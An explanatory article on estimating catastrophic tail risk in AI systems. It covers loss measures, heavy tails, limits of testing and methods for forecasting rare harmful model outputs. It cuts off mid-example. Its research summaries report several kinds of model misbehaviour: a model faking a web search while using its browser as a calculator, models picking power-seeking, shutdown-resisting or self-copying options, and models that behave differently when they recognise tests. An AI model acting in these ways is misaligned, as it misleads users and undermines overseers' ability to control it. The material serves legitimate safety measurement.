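# Catastrophic Tail Risks and Typical Failure Rates in AI Systems

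## Failure rates, loss sizes and the measures of extreme loss

Tail risk is the risk of rare outcomes that are far worse than the typical failure. An artificial intelligence (AI) system's typical failure might be giving a customer a wrong answer, while a tail outcome might be the shutdown of a payment network. Developers usually report a failure rate, which is the share of uses in which a system does something it should not, regardless of how much harm results. This rate can fall for years while the worst possible failure stays just as likely or becomes more likely. Most of the tools for analyzing this problem come from insurance, statistics and bank regulation, where it arose long before it did in machine learning.

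Training and scale are both reasons to expect the gap in AI. Developers typically train a system to do well on average, and *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the non-profit Alignment Research Center, argues that such training can leave the probability of very harmful rare events uncontrolled. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, by Angell, Singhal and colleagues, points out that when people query models billions of times a day, even rare worst-case behaviour will occur. At three billion uses a day, a failure with a one-in-a-trillion chance per use would occur about once a year.

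### Frequency, severity and expected loss

Frequency is how often failures happen. Severity is the size of the harm when one does, in money, lives or another stated unit. The European Union's AI Act treats risk in the same way: in the European Commission's text of *Article 3*, risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Multiplying the two, and scaling up by use, gives the expected loss, the average that losses would settle at over a very long run of years:

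expected annual loss = uses per year × probability of failure per use × average severity

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a blueprint for insuring AI agents (programs that take actions on a user's behalf), centres its pricing formula on usage, loss frequency and loss severity. Usage is easy to meter, but frequency is much harder to estimate because actuarial tables, which show how often each kind of loss occurs, do not yet exist for AI. According to the blueprint, they will go out of date quickly once they do. For severity, *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) uses neighbouring fields such as cyber incidents to set out a scale of losses, from small customer-service disputes to billion-dollar disruption of payment systems. It does not estimate how often AI agents would cause any of these.

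A failure is also not yet a harm. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a preprint on evaluating deployed AI systems, splits the expected loss per use into three factors:

E[L] = P(F) × P(H | F) × E[S | H, F]

Here F is a failure, H is the event that the failure harms someone after the safeguards have acted, and S is the severity of that harm. An approval step that catches a mistaken refund lowers the second factor, the probability that a failure causes harm, but does not change the failure rate. The formula leaves out harm that occurs without a failure, from misuse or from behaviour the developer intended. Srivastava offers it as an identity for organising evidence and does not claim that it forecasts losses. Srivastava also keeps expected loss separate from tail loss.

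### Two systems with opposite records

An example shows why that separation matters. Two AI systems each handle a billion uses a year. System A fails in 1 use in 100, and each failure costs $1, so its expected annual loss is $10 million from 10 million failures.

System B fails in only 1 use in 1,000, also at $1 per failure, which costs $1 million a year. But each use also carries a one-in-a-trillion chance of a $100 billion loss. Over a billion uses a year, the chance of such a loss is 0.1%, which adds $100 million to the expected annual loss. The total is about $101 million, ten times A's expected loss, even though B fails a tenth as often.

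B's owner would probably never see this in the accounts, because B has a 99% chance of going ten years without a disaster and about a 90% chance of going a century without one. In each year without a disaster, B loses about $1 million, so anyone comparing the two records would choose B.

*Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) uses the same structure in its example of a warehouse where an AI-driven robot takes over the picking of goods. With probability 1 − ε, the outcome follows a distribution that engineers already know from older machines, and with a small probability ε, it follows a second distribution with far larger extremes. Experts choose ε by judgement until data arrive, so the number with the least data behind it determines the result of a comparison like that of A and B.

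### Value at risk and expected shortfall

Banks have long summarised extreme losses in one figure, value at risk (VaR). The 99% annual VaR is the level that losses exceed in only 1% of years. For a loss L and a confidence level c:

VaR(c) = the smallest x for which P(L ≤ x) ≥ c

System A's losses hardly vary because they are the sum of millions of small independent failures, so its 99% VaR is just above $10 million. System B's 99% VaR is about $1 million. The disaster barely affects this figure because its annual probability is 0.1%, and the measure leaves out the worst 1% of outcomes. For the same system, VaR at the 99.95% confidence level is about $100 billion.

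The trouble lies in the question that VaR answers. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, put it as the minimum loss in the worst 1% of cases, and note that two portfolios can share a VaR and differ dramatically in what lies beyond it. Their alternative, expected shortfall, is the average loss within those worst cases. Written for losses rather than profits, it is the average of VaR over every confidence level from c up to 1:

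ES(c) = 1/(1 − c) × ∫ VaR(u) du, with u running from c to 1

Disaster years, with losses of $100 billion each, make up one tenth of B's worst 1% of years. They contribute $10 billion to the average loss across that worst 1%, and the ordinary years add less than $1 million.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary failure rate | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Expected annual loss | $10 million | about $101 million |
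| 99% VaR | about $10 million | about $1 million |
| 99% expected shortfall | about $10 million | about $10 billion |

The exact wording of the definition matters when many years have the same loss. Suppose B's ordinary losses were exactly $1 million every year, so that its 99% VaR was also $1 million. Averaging the years with losses at or above that level would include every year and give $101 million, while averaging only the years strictly above it would include just the disasters and give $100 billion. Acerbi and Tasche's definition averages exactly the worst 1% of years, counting all the disasters and enough ordinary years to make up the rest, which gives $10 billion.

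VaR's second defect is that it can make a collection of risks look safer than it is. If eleven firms each run their own copy of B, and disasters strike independently, their separate 99% VaR figures add up to about $11 million. But the chance of at least one disaster among the eleven is about 1.1% a year, just over the 1% threshold, so the 99% VaR of the whole group is about $100 billion. A regulator who set each firm's reserves by its own VaR would end up with total reserves about nine thousand times smaller than the group's VaR. The expected shortfall of a group, by contrast, is never more than the sum of the separate figures. Here the separate figures add up to $110 billion, and the group's figure is a little over $100 billion.

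After the trading losses of 2008, the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, replaced VaR with expected shortfall. Its summary, *The market risk framework in brief* (2019), lists poor measurement of tail risk among the faults of the older VaR-based rules. The rulebook of the Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the committee, sets the confidence level at 97.5%, at which B's expected shortfall is about $4 billion. Machine-learning researchers mostly call the measure CVaR, for conditional value at risk, and some train models to minimise it.

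Expected shortfall is only as accurate as the estimates used to calculate it. B's expected shortfall of $10 billion depends almost entirely on the one-in-a-trillion chance and the $100 billion loss. If the true chance were one in ten trillion, the expected shortfall would be $1 billion, but B's record of small losses would look the same.

### Heavy tails and the trouble with averages

System B can have only one kind of disaster, of a known size, but most hazards produce a range of large losses. For these hazards, it is important to know how quickly the probability of a loss falls as its size grows. The textbook chapter *Tail Events and Black Swans*, from the AI Safety Book, contrasts shark attacks with wildfires. A shark cannot attack many people at once, so no single attack adds much to the total harm. Fire spreads from tree to tree, and a few huge fires may account for most of the forest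 that burns. In a heavy-tailed distribution, such as that of wildfire losses, very large losses are likely enough that a few can dominate the total.

The normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, has thin tails. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, gives the chance of a value more than 3 standard deviations above the mean as 0.00135, and of one more than 6 above as roughly one in a billion. Doubling the distance makes the event more than a million times rarer. The standard heavy-tailed example is the Pareto distribution, for which the chance that a loss X exceeds x is

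P(X > x) = (θ / x)^α, for x ≥ θ

where θ is the smallest possible loss and α, the tail index, sets how fast the tail thins. A lower α means a heavier tail. With α = 1.1, doubling the size of a loss makes it only about 2.1 times rarer, and this holds at every size, from the smallest losses to the largest.

When α is above 1, the mean exists and equals αθ/(α − 1). If θ = $1 million and α = 1.1, the mean loss is $11 million, but half of all losses are below $1.9 million and about 93% are below the mean. Losses above $534 million occur once in 1,000 times on average, so a record of 1,000 losses has a 37% chance of containing none. Yet these losses make up 53% of the true mean. An analyst whose record lacks them will find an average of around $5 million, less than half the true mean, and cannot tell from the data that anything is missing.

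Adding data improves the estimate of a heavy-tailed mean very slowly. Taleb compares the normal distribution with a Pareto that matches the "80/20" rule, under which 20% of people own 80% of the land. Averaging about 100 billion observations from this Pareto gives the same precision as averaging 30 from the normal distribution. Estimating α first and computing the mean from the formula works better than averaging, because the estimated α also accounts for losses larger than any in the record. This is extrapolation, so its accuracy depends on whether the same curve continues beyond the recorded losses.

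When α is 1 or less, expected loss and expected shortfall are both infinite, although VaR is still finite at every confidence level below 100%. The average of past losses tends to rise as the record grows, instead of converging. With α = 2/3, a record a hundred times longer typically has an average about ten times higher.

Some real losses appear to have a tail index α below 1, which implies an infinite mean. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) collects estimates from many fields. Studies of nuclear power accidents and of cyber losses put α between 0.6 and 0.7. For banks' operational losses, such as those from fraud or system breakdowns, the estimates range from 0.7 to 1.2 across eight lines of business. Six of the eight are below 1, but the difference is statistically significant for only two. Casualties in pandemics and large earthquakes also have indices below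 1. None of these estimates is for AI. Cyber losses are probably the closest comparison, since software faults also spread by copying, but there have been too few AI disasters to test the analogy.

Chen and Wang accept that no loss can be infinite, because the world contains a finite amount of money, but reply that infinite-mean models often fit the data better and that cutting them off at some maximum can give unstable or misleading results. Capping losses makes the mean finite, but its value then mostly reflects the choice of cap. With θ still at $1 million and α at 2/3, the mean is about $137 million if losses are capped at $100 billion and about $1.4 billion if they are capped at $100 trillion.

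### Prevention, limitation and transfer

A homeowner worried about burglary can install an alarm, buy a safe, or take out insurance. The alarm makes a burglary less likely, the safe makes it less costly, and the policy moves the cost to someone else. The same choices exist for an AI system with a dangerous tail: prevention lowers the probability of the extreme loss, limitation lowers its size, and transfer changes who pays. (Economists call limitation "self-insurance", a confusing name, since no insurer takes part.)

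Taleb has a thought experiment about when to focus on failure rates and when to focus on loss sizes. An ordinary plane crash kills a few hundred people at most, so safety managers rightly work on making crashes rarer. If one crash could kill everyone who had ever flown, he argues, they should stop counting crashes and work on reducing the harm a crash does.

Suppose engineers make System B's disaster ten times less likely. The expected loss from disasters falls from $100 million a year to $10 million, and the 99% expected shortfall falls from $10 billion to $1 billion. Capping the loss at $10 billion and leaving the probability alone lowers both measures by the same amounts, so neither measure distinguishes the two changes. But the worst year still costs $100 billion if only the probability falls, compared with $10 billion under the cap. An owner or a country that could survive only the smaller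 loss has a strong reason to prefer the cap. A cap may also be easier to verify. Srivastava asks for limits on an AI system's actions that work whatever the model outputs. An engineer can test a spending limit directly, whereas nobody can run ten trillion trials to confirm a probability.

Transferring the risk to an insurer changes who bears the financial loss, but does not by itself make the disaster less likely or smaller. If an insurer agreed to pay B's $100 billion loss in full, B's owner would swap a small chance of ruin for a yearly premium of at least $100 million, enough to cover the expected claims. The people harmed could receive compensation, though money does not undo a death. An insurer can require safeguards before it offers cover, and these may prevent or limit the harm. Compensation depends on the insurer being able to pay, which is doubtful when one fault strikes many policyholders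 at once.

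## What test results can say about failures at deployment scale

### The arithmetic of clean tests

A developer runs 10,000 tests of an AI system and sees no failures. If each use fails with the same probability p, independently of the others, then

P(at least one failure in n uses) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

and the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)^n. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the developer would still have a 37% chance of passing all 10,000 tests, so the clean record cannot rule that rate out. To find the rates it does rule out, set the chance of a clean run to 5% and solve for p:

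(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

If a system passes n tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 3/n, because a system with a higher rate would pass all n tests less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the bound is 3 in 10,000, and a system that failed at that rate would fail 300,000 times in a billion uses. A single failure among the tests raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

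The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, and the test record would look the same. Lowering the bound to one failure per billion uses takes 3 billion clean tests. Lowering it to one per trillion, the rate of System B's disaster, would take 3 trillion, or 3,000 years of that system's traffic. A clean run of n tests also puts the same limit of 3/n on the rates of trivial errors and disasters, although the acceptable rate of disasters is many orders of magnitude lower.

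### Lessons from flight software

Aircraft engineers faced this problem before anyone deployed a language model. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) discuss a requirement that critical flight systems fail less than once in a billion hours. They point out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

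In the same year, Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long it would take to confirm such a figure by testing. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, its average time to failure is about 10 billion hours. Engineers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a single failure with one test machine, or 114 years with 10,000 machines running at the same time.

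Software does not wear out, but its failures can still be given a probability. Butler and Finelli explain that a program handles a given input either correctly or incorrectly, and the chance comes from not knowing which inputs will arrive. Language models usually add a second source of chance because they generate text partly at random, so they can answer the same question differently each time.

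Testing still takes too long when engineers repair each bug as it appears. In one program that Butler and Finelli analysed, the failure probability per input was 98% after the first repair and less than 0.1% after the sixth. Extrapolating this trend, they estimated that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the reliability that flight software needs. Finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years of testing, because each successive bug causes failures less often.

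How much redundancy helps depends on whether the copies fail independently. Suppose three teams write the same program separately, each version fails once in a million inputs, and the majority decides the output. If the errors are unrelated, two or more versions fail together about three times in a trillion inputs. But Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared errors than would be expected if the versions failed independently. Confirming independence at very low failure rates would take about as much testing as confirming the failure rate directly. A developer who multiplies the miss rates of several AI monitors has the same problem, since monitors trained on similar data may miss the same cases.

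Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar limit by asking what someone should believe after watching a program run without failure for t₀ hours. For an observer who starts with no information about the failure rate, they derive

P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so 1,000 hours without a failure justify only even odds of another 1,000 without one. Applied to uses instead of hours, the formula gives a system that has passed 10,000 tests without a failure about one chance in 100,000 of getting through a billion uses without one. An observer can be more confident only by bringing in other evidence, and the added confidence then rests almost entirely on that evidence. Someone who wants even odds on a million failure-free hours after testing for 1,000 must essentially have held that belief before the test began.

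Since then, computing has become cheap enough for engineers to run huge numbers of simulated tests. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) judged the basic message of their earlier argument still valid. The limit they described depends on the system and the evidence available, and they never claimed a fixed number for it. They argued that with very large numbers of tests, more of the doubt concerns the test environment and the method of judging outputs. If that method misses half of all failures, a run with no detected failures is consistent with a failure rate twice as high. If it always misses one kind of failure, the tests put no limit on how often that kind occurs.

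### Replaying real conversations before release

All of this assumes that the test inputs resemble those the system will receive in use. AI developers often test with prompts chosen because they are difficult or adversarial, so the share of failures in those tests is a poor guide to the rate in ordinary use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that OpenAI has developed to make test inputs more like those in ordinary use.

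The team takes ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removes identifying details, and cuts each one off after a randomly chosen user message. The unreleased model then writes the next reply, and another model grades it against a list of misbehaviours. For GPT-5.4, the list had 20 categories, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about the use of a tool. The team predicts that each category will be as common after release as it is in these replies. Once the model is public, the team runs the same graders on real traffic and compares the results. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series deployments between August 2025 and March 2026.

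Replaying real conversations also makes it harder for a model to detect that it is being tested, and detecting this could change its behaviour. The team used a detector to tell tests from real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each conventional evaluation as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. On this and two other measures of test awareness, the rates for replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real ones.

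The forecasts were informative for misbehaviour that occurs at least a few times per 100,000 replies. When a category's real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5 between models, the method predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. Where the team could compare the method with tests built from prompts that had caused trouble before, the method was right 92% of the time and the tests were right 54% of the time. Predicted rates typically differed from the real ones by a factor of about 1.75. For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue.

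The largest prediction error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later measured 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute the error mainly to differences between the test setup and the live system, such as how tools responded. They calculate that if the two had matched perfectly, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. A rate estimated from real conversations can therefore still be badly wrong if the test setup differs from the live system.

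Sample size also limits how rare a misbehaviour the method can detect. After GPT-5.4's release, the team audited about 700,000 replies from real traffic for kinds of misbehaviour that were not on its list. It assumed that it would recognise a new kind if at least ten examples appeared, and it allowed for up to ten new kinds. On those assumptions, it could reliably detect only misbehaviour that occurred in at least 0.003% of replies, or about 1 in 35,000. If a perfect judge had found all 700,000 replies clean, the rule of three would give a bound nearly seven times lower. The team found no new kinds, but a misbehaviour just below the threshold could still occur more than 28,000 times in a billion replies.

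Catastrophic failures may be much rarer than that. Williams and colleagues give the example of a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations, which a simulation of 1 million would probably miss. By the formula for repeated trials, the chance of missing it is about 90%, yet a billion conversations would contain about 100 cases. They suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for the bias. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) cite the same difficulty in detecting rare failures as a reason to use rare-event simulation. Neither approach would reveal a failure that depends on a new ability or tool that the old conversations never used.

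### From yes-or-no results to elicitation probabilities

A test that records only whether a reply was harmful does not show how likely a harmful reply was. Two queries may both get safe replies even though one has a 1-in-100 chance of a harmful reply and the other a 1-in-a-billion chance. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use such differences in probability to forecast failures that have not yet appeared in any test, in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*.

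Their basic quantity is the elicitation probability, the chance that a given query produces a specified unwanted behaviour when the model answers it once. One way to measure it is to ask the same query many times and count how often the behaviour occurs. When the behaviour is one exact sentence, calculating the probability that the model assigns to that sentence takes much less computation and works even when the probability is tiny.

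If n users each send one query, and query i has elicitation probability pᵢ, the chance of at least one unwanted reply is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

When all the probabilities are equal, this reduces to the formula for clean tests. The total risk can be large even if the risk from each query is small. For example, 100,000 queries with a 1-in-100,000 chance each have a 63% chance of producing at least one unwanted reply. In practice, the probabilities vary enormously, and the few queries with the highest probabilities often account for much of the risk. Jones and colleagues therefore forecast how the highest elicitation probability grows as the number of queries increases.

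They start by giving each query a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p, from −2.63 at a probability of one in a million to −1.53 at 1% and 0.37 at 50%. It grows without limit as p approaches 1, so a straight line drawn through the scores can never predict a probability above 100%.

The next step relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample and extrapolates beyond them. One of its central results is that, under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample tends towards one of three families of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores belong to the Gumbel family. They motivate the choice by analogy with the way language models improve during training, and do not derive it from how models produce rare outputs. For scores in this family, the share S(ψ) of queries scoring above ψ approximately follows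 a straight line at the top of the range, once the share is on a logarithmic scale:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, with a negative

They estimate a and b by fitting a line to the ten highest scores in the test set. In a set of 1,000 queries, the tenth-highest score marks roughly the top 1%, and the highest marks roughly the top 0.1%.

To forecast for n queries, let Q(n) be the score that a fraction 1/n of queries exceed, which is roughly the highest score to expect among n queries. Substituting it into the line gives

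−ln n = aQ(n) + b

and therefore

Q(n) = −(ln n + b) / a

Jones and colleagues print this last formula with −b instead of +b, which does not follow from the line before it and appears to be a slip. Converting the score back into a probability p(n) gives

−ln p(n) = e^(b/a) × n^(1/a)

Because a is negative, −ln p(n) shrinks as n grows, and each tenfold increase in n multiplies it by the same factor.

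### A worked example

Suppose the highest elicitation probability, p, is one in a million among 100 queries and one in 10,000 among 1,000 queries. Then −ln p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, a reduction of one third. If the trend continues, each further tenfold increase in queries reduces −ln p by a third of its remaining value.

| Number of queries | −ln p for the top query | Top elicitation probability |
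|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% |
| 1 billion | 0.8 | 45% |

In a test of 1,000 queries, even the most dangerous one would get a harmful reply only once in 10,000 attempts, but the forecast for 100,000 queries includes one that would get a harmful reply about once in 60. These numbers correspond to a ≈ −5.7 and b ≈ −19.5. The sign of b matters, because with the same constants the formula as printed would give a top probability above 99% at 100,000 queries.

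The last row depends on the straight-line trend measured between 100 and 1,000 queries continuing for another six orders of magnitude.

### How well the forecasts performed

Jones and colleagues first tested the method on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological topics. For each topic, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained to be helpful without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw out the information. The team measured the probability that each of four models from 2024 would respond to a query with a specified harmful sentence. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability in sets of 10,000 to 90,000, then compared the forecasts with the actual values.

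For comparison, the team also fitted a normal curve to all the scores in the test set and extrapolated from it. This baseline, which they call log-normal, relies mostly on typical queries, whereas the Gumbel method uses only the ten highest-scoring ones. The table gives average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Gumbel method | Log-normal baseline |
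|---|---|---|
| Dangerous information: highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Dangerous information: share of queries above a set probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Dangerous information: chance of at least one harmful reply | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned choices: highest elicitation probability | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned choices: share of instructions that produce them | 1.05 | 4.1 |

An average error of 1.7 corresponds to a factor of about 50, and an error of 2.4 to a factor of about 250. The Gumbel forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, and the baseline forecasts were too low in 72%. This difference matters for safety because a developer who relies on a forecast that is too low may release a model that needs more work. Increasing the test set from 100 queries to 1,000 reduced the Gumbel method's average error by about 0.7.

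Some forecasts missed by far more than the average error. Jones and colleagues report that the forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If that figure and the average error describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by an average factor of more than 3,000. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so even a large ratio could be a small absolute difference. But a tiny probability can produce many failures over billions of queries, and the forecast number of failures is wrong by the same factor as the probability.

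Defining harm as producing one exact sentence is also narrow, since a model can give the same instructions in many different words. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the team instead sampled 100 to 500 answers per query and checked each for a key term. The method predicted 75% of the cases in which some query in the larger set reached a 50% elicitation probability but no test query did. With 500 answers per query, the smallest non-zero estimate is 1 in 500, so this version cannot measure the one-in-a-million probabilities in the worked example.

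The last two rows of the table come from tests of power-seeking and related behaviour. Developers usually give a model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that might make it a medical or sales assistant. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 of these prompts and used them when asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions. Each question offered an acceptable action and a misaligned one, such as gaining power, resisting shutdown, or copying the model's data to an outside location. The elicitation probability was the chance that the model would choose the misaligned option.

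Here the forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. The forecasts matter most in practice for questions where no test prompt made the misaligned answer the more likely one. On those questions, the error rose to 0.14 and the baseline's to 0.18, a much smaller advantage. The two methods also had similar errors when the team combined answers across random sets of ten questions. These errors are hard to compare with those for dangerous information, because one of two options usually has a far higher probability than one exact sentence. The authors also caution that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match its behaviour on open-ended tasks.

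### When the assumptions fail

The forecasts assume that queries in deployment come from the same distribution as those in the test. Suppose 1 in 10,000 real queries comes from a use the testers never considered. A test set of 1,000 would have about a 10% chance of containing at least one, while 100,000 real queries would include about ten. The fitted line gives no upper bound on how dangerous those ten are. Jones and colleagues varied only the number of queries, so they did not test shifts of this kind. They propose drawing test sets from past usage or small trial releases.

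They also assume that users do not adapt. A person trying to misuse a model can search for dangerous queries by rewording a request after each refusal, so their queries are not a random sample. Even without rewording, someone who found the 1.7% query in the worked example could send it 100 times and have about an 80% chance of at least one success. If that person posted it online, thousands of others could do the same. The forecast for 100,000 independently written queries would then be far too low, because the traffic would include many copies of the most dangerous one.

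Even with stable traffic and passive users, the trend may not stay linear beyond the test data. The line is fitted to only ten points, and a test set may be too small to reach the part of the distribution where the linear trend holds. If some feature of the model kept every elicitation probability below 1%, for example, the true curve would level off and the forecast would be too high. If the scores followed a heavier-tailed family than the Gumbel, the forecast would eventually be too low. The tests extrapolated by at most about three orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work for billions of queries, but they had no data at that scale to check it.

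They also suggest using the method after release, when a developer could track the highest elicitation probability in live traffic and forecast how much longer the deployment could continue at low risk. Using live queries reduces the problem of outdated test sets. But the developer must already have specified the behaviour to measure, and a forecast based on a gradual trend would miss a new kind of query that elicits the behaviour the first time someone sends it.

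## Estimating the probability of failures too rare to observe

Jones and colleagues mostly used the probability that a model outputs one exact harmful sentence, because measuring the chance of a harmful answer in any wording takes too many samples when that chance is tiny.

Researchers are developing three ways to estimate the probability of very rare failures with less work. Importance sampling draws answers from an altered model that fails more often, then corrects the estimate for the alteration. Sequential simulation reaches a rare event through a series of milder, more common ones. The third method tries to calculate the probability from the numbers inside the network, without producing the failure.

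### Harmful answers from models that usually refuse

A model that refuses a harmful request once may comply if someone sends the same request again. Angell and colleagues measured how often this happens in five safety-trained open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They used 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without adding any of the tricks people use to get around refusals.

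Each model first answered each request greedily, always choosing the most probable next word. It then answered each request 10,000 times with ordinary random sampling, and another AI model judged which answers were harmful.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
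| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful greedy answer to about 5 of the 313 requests, but in 10,000 attempts per request it gave at least one harmful answer to about 232. Repeated sampling also changed which model looked safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B with few samples per request, but to more with 1,000.

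The last column depends heavily on the judge, because one flagged answer among 10,000 is enough to count a request. If the judge wrongly flagged 1 safe answer in 10,000, it would count 63% of requests even for a model that never gave a harmful answer. The judge seems to do better than this, at least on Olmo's answers, because an error rate of about 1 in 50,000 would account for Olmo's 17.9% even if every flag were a mistake.

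### Importance sampling

That experiment took more than 15 million answers. Importance sampling cuts the cost by drawing answers from a second model, altered so that it gives harmful answers more often. Each harmful answer then counts for less, in proportion to how much more likely the altered model was to write it. With k answers, x₁ to xₖ, from the altered model,

estimated probability = (1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

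Here h(xᵢ) is 1 if the judge finds the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. p(xᵢ) is the probability that the original model writes that exact answer, and q(xᵢ) is the probability that the altered model does. Anyone with access to both models can calculate these probabilities, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word.

Suppose the original model has only one harmful answer to a request and gives it 1 time in 10,000, while the altered model gives it 1 time in 5. About 100 of 500 answers from the altered model will be harmful. Each harmful answer has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.2 = 0.0005, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0005 / 500 = 0.0001, which matches the original model's rate. If the tester had drawn the 500 answers from the original model, there would be a 95% chance that none was harmful. Direct sampling would need about 1.25 million answers to be as precise as the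 weighted estimate.

Real models have many possible harmful answers, and the altered model may make some more likely and others less likely. Suppose the original model also gives a second harmful answer 1 time in 10,000, but the altered model gives it only 1 time in 100,000. The true probability of harm is then 2 in 10,000. A run of 500 answers has a 99.5% chance of missing the second answer, in which case the estimate will be about half the true value. If the second answer appears once, its weight of 10 pushes the estimate to about 2%, which is about 100 times the true value. The average over a great many runs would be correct, but a tester usually has only one run.

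A stronger alteration produces more harmful answers, but it also makes the altered model resemble the original less, so the weights become more uneven. Angell and colleagues used a tenth of the requests to search for the version of the altered model whose estimates should vary least, then used that version for all the requests.

Importance sampling estimates from 1,000 weighted answers generally agreed with direct sampling estimates from 10,000 answers. Across the benchmarks, importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, and 500 were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. Another test used harmless but leading questions, 20 that invited flattery and 20 that invited made-up facts. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for flattery, the rarer of the two faults.

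These checks cover only failures common enough to find by direct sampling. The team excluded requests for which 10,000 direct samples contained no harmful answer, because there was no measured rate to compare with the estimate. By the rule of three, finding no harmful answers in 10,000 samples shows only that the probability is likely below 3 in 10,000. For one request to Phi-4, the method gave an estimate of 5 in a trillion, and nobody has an independent measurement to check it against.

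### The effect of rewording

Users often word the same request differently. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get around refusals. Rewording often changed the estimated probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. For a request about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability rose from about 1 in 1 million with the original wording to 19% with the worst of the 25 rewordings. Llama-3.1-8B's rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28%.

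An accurate estimate for one wording can therefore be a poor guide to the risk from a request. To estimate the risk across many wordings, the team measured the share of test queries with a probability of harm at or below a level τ. If this share is F(τ), and n new queries come independently from the same source, then

P(at least one query has a probability above τ) = 1 − F(τ)ⁿ

They split the 7,725 reworded requests at random and used 30% of them to predict the highest probabilities among the other 70%. The predictions were close, but each request had 25 versions, so a random split would put versions of nearly every request in both groups. That made the test easier than predicting a model's response to unfamiliar requests.

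Risk can come from variation between queries or from variation between answers to the same query. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30 fewer rollouts* points out that the trend found by Jones and colleagues may mostly reflect the mix of prompts in a dataset and reveal less about how a model's answers vary in one situation. Angell and colleagues help connect the two by estimating the probability of any harmful answer instead of the probability of an exact sentence.

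Their method needs access to the model's parameters, so outside testers cannot use it on commercial models available only through an interface. They also tested it only on single answers from models that do not reason step by step before replying.

### Sequential simulation

RARETRAP, the rare-event method of Eshra and colleagues, requires no access to the model beyond sending prompts and reading replies. The tester supplies a source of random prompts, a score for the severity of each reply, and a threshold. The method estimates the probability that a random prompt gets a reply that scores at or above the threshold, and it returns examples of prompts that do.

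It treats this small probability as a product of larger ones. If F₁, F₂, …, Fₘ are increasingly severe events, and each can happen only if the one before it does, then

P(Fₘ) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × … × P(Fₘ | Fₘ₋₁)

where P(F₂ | F₁) is the probability of F₂ among cases in which F₁ occurs.

The method starts with 1,000 random prompts and keeps the 100 whose replies score highest. The lowest score among these 100 becomes the cutoff. The method then makes small random changes to the 100 prompts until it has a new set of 1,000. If a change takes a prompt's score below the cutoff, the method discards the change and counts the old prompt again. These rules are meant to make the new set representative of all prompts above the cutoff. The process repeats until the replies reach the threshold.

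One test estimated how often Claude Sonnet 4.6, set to high reasoning effort, would produce at least 20,000 tokens in reply to a random prompt. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

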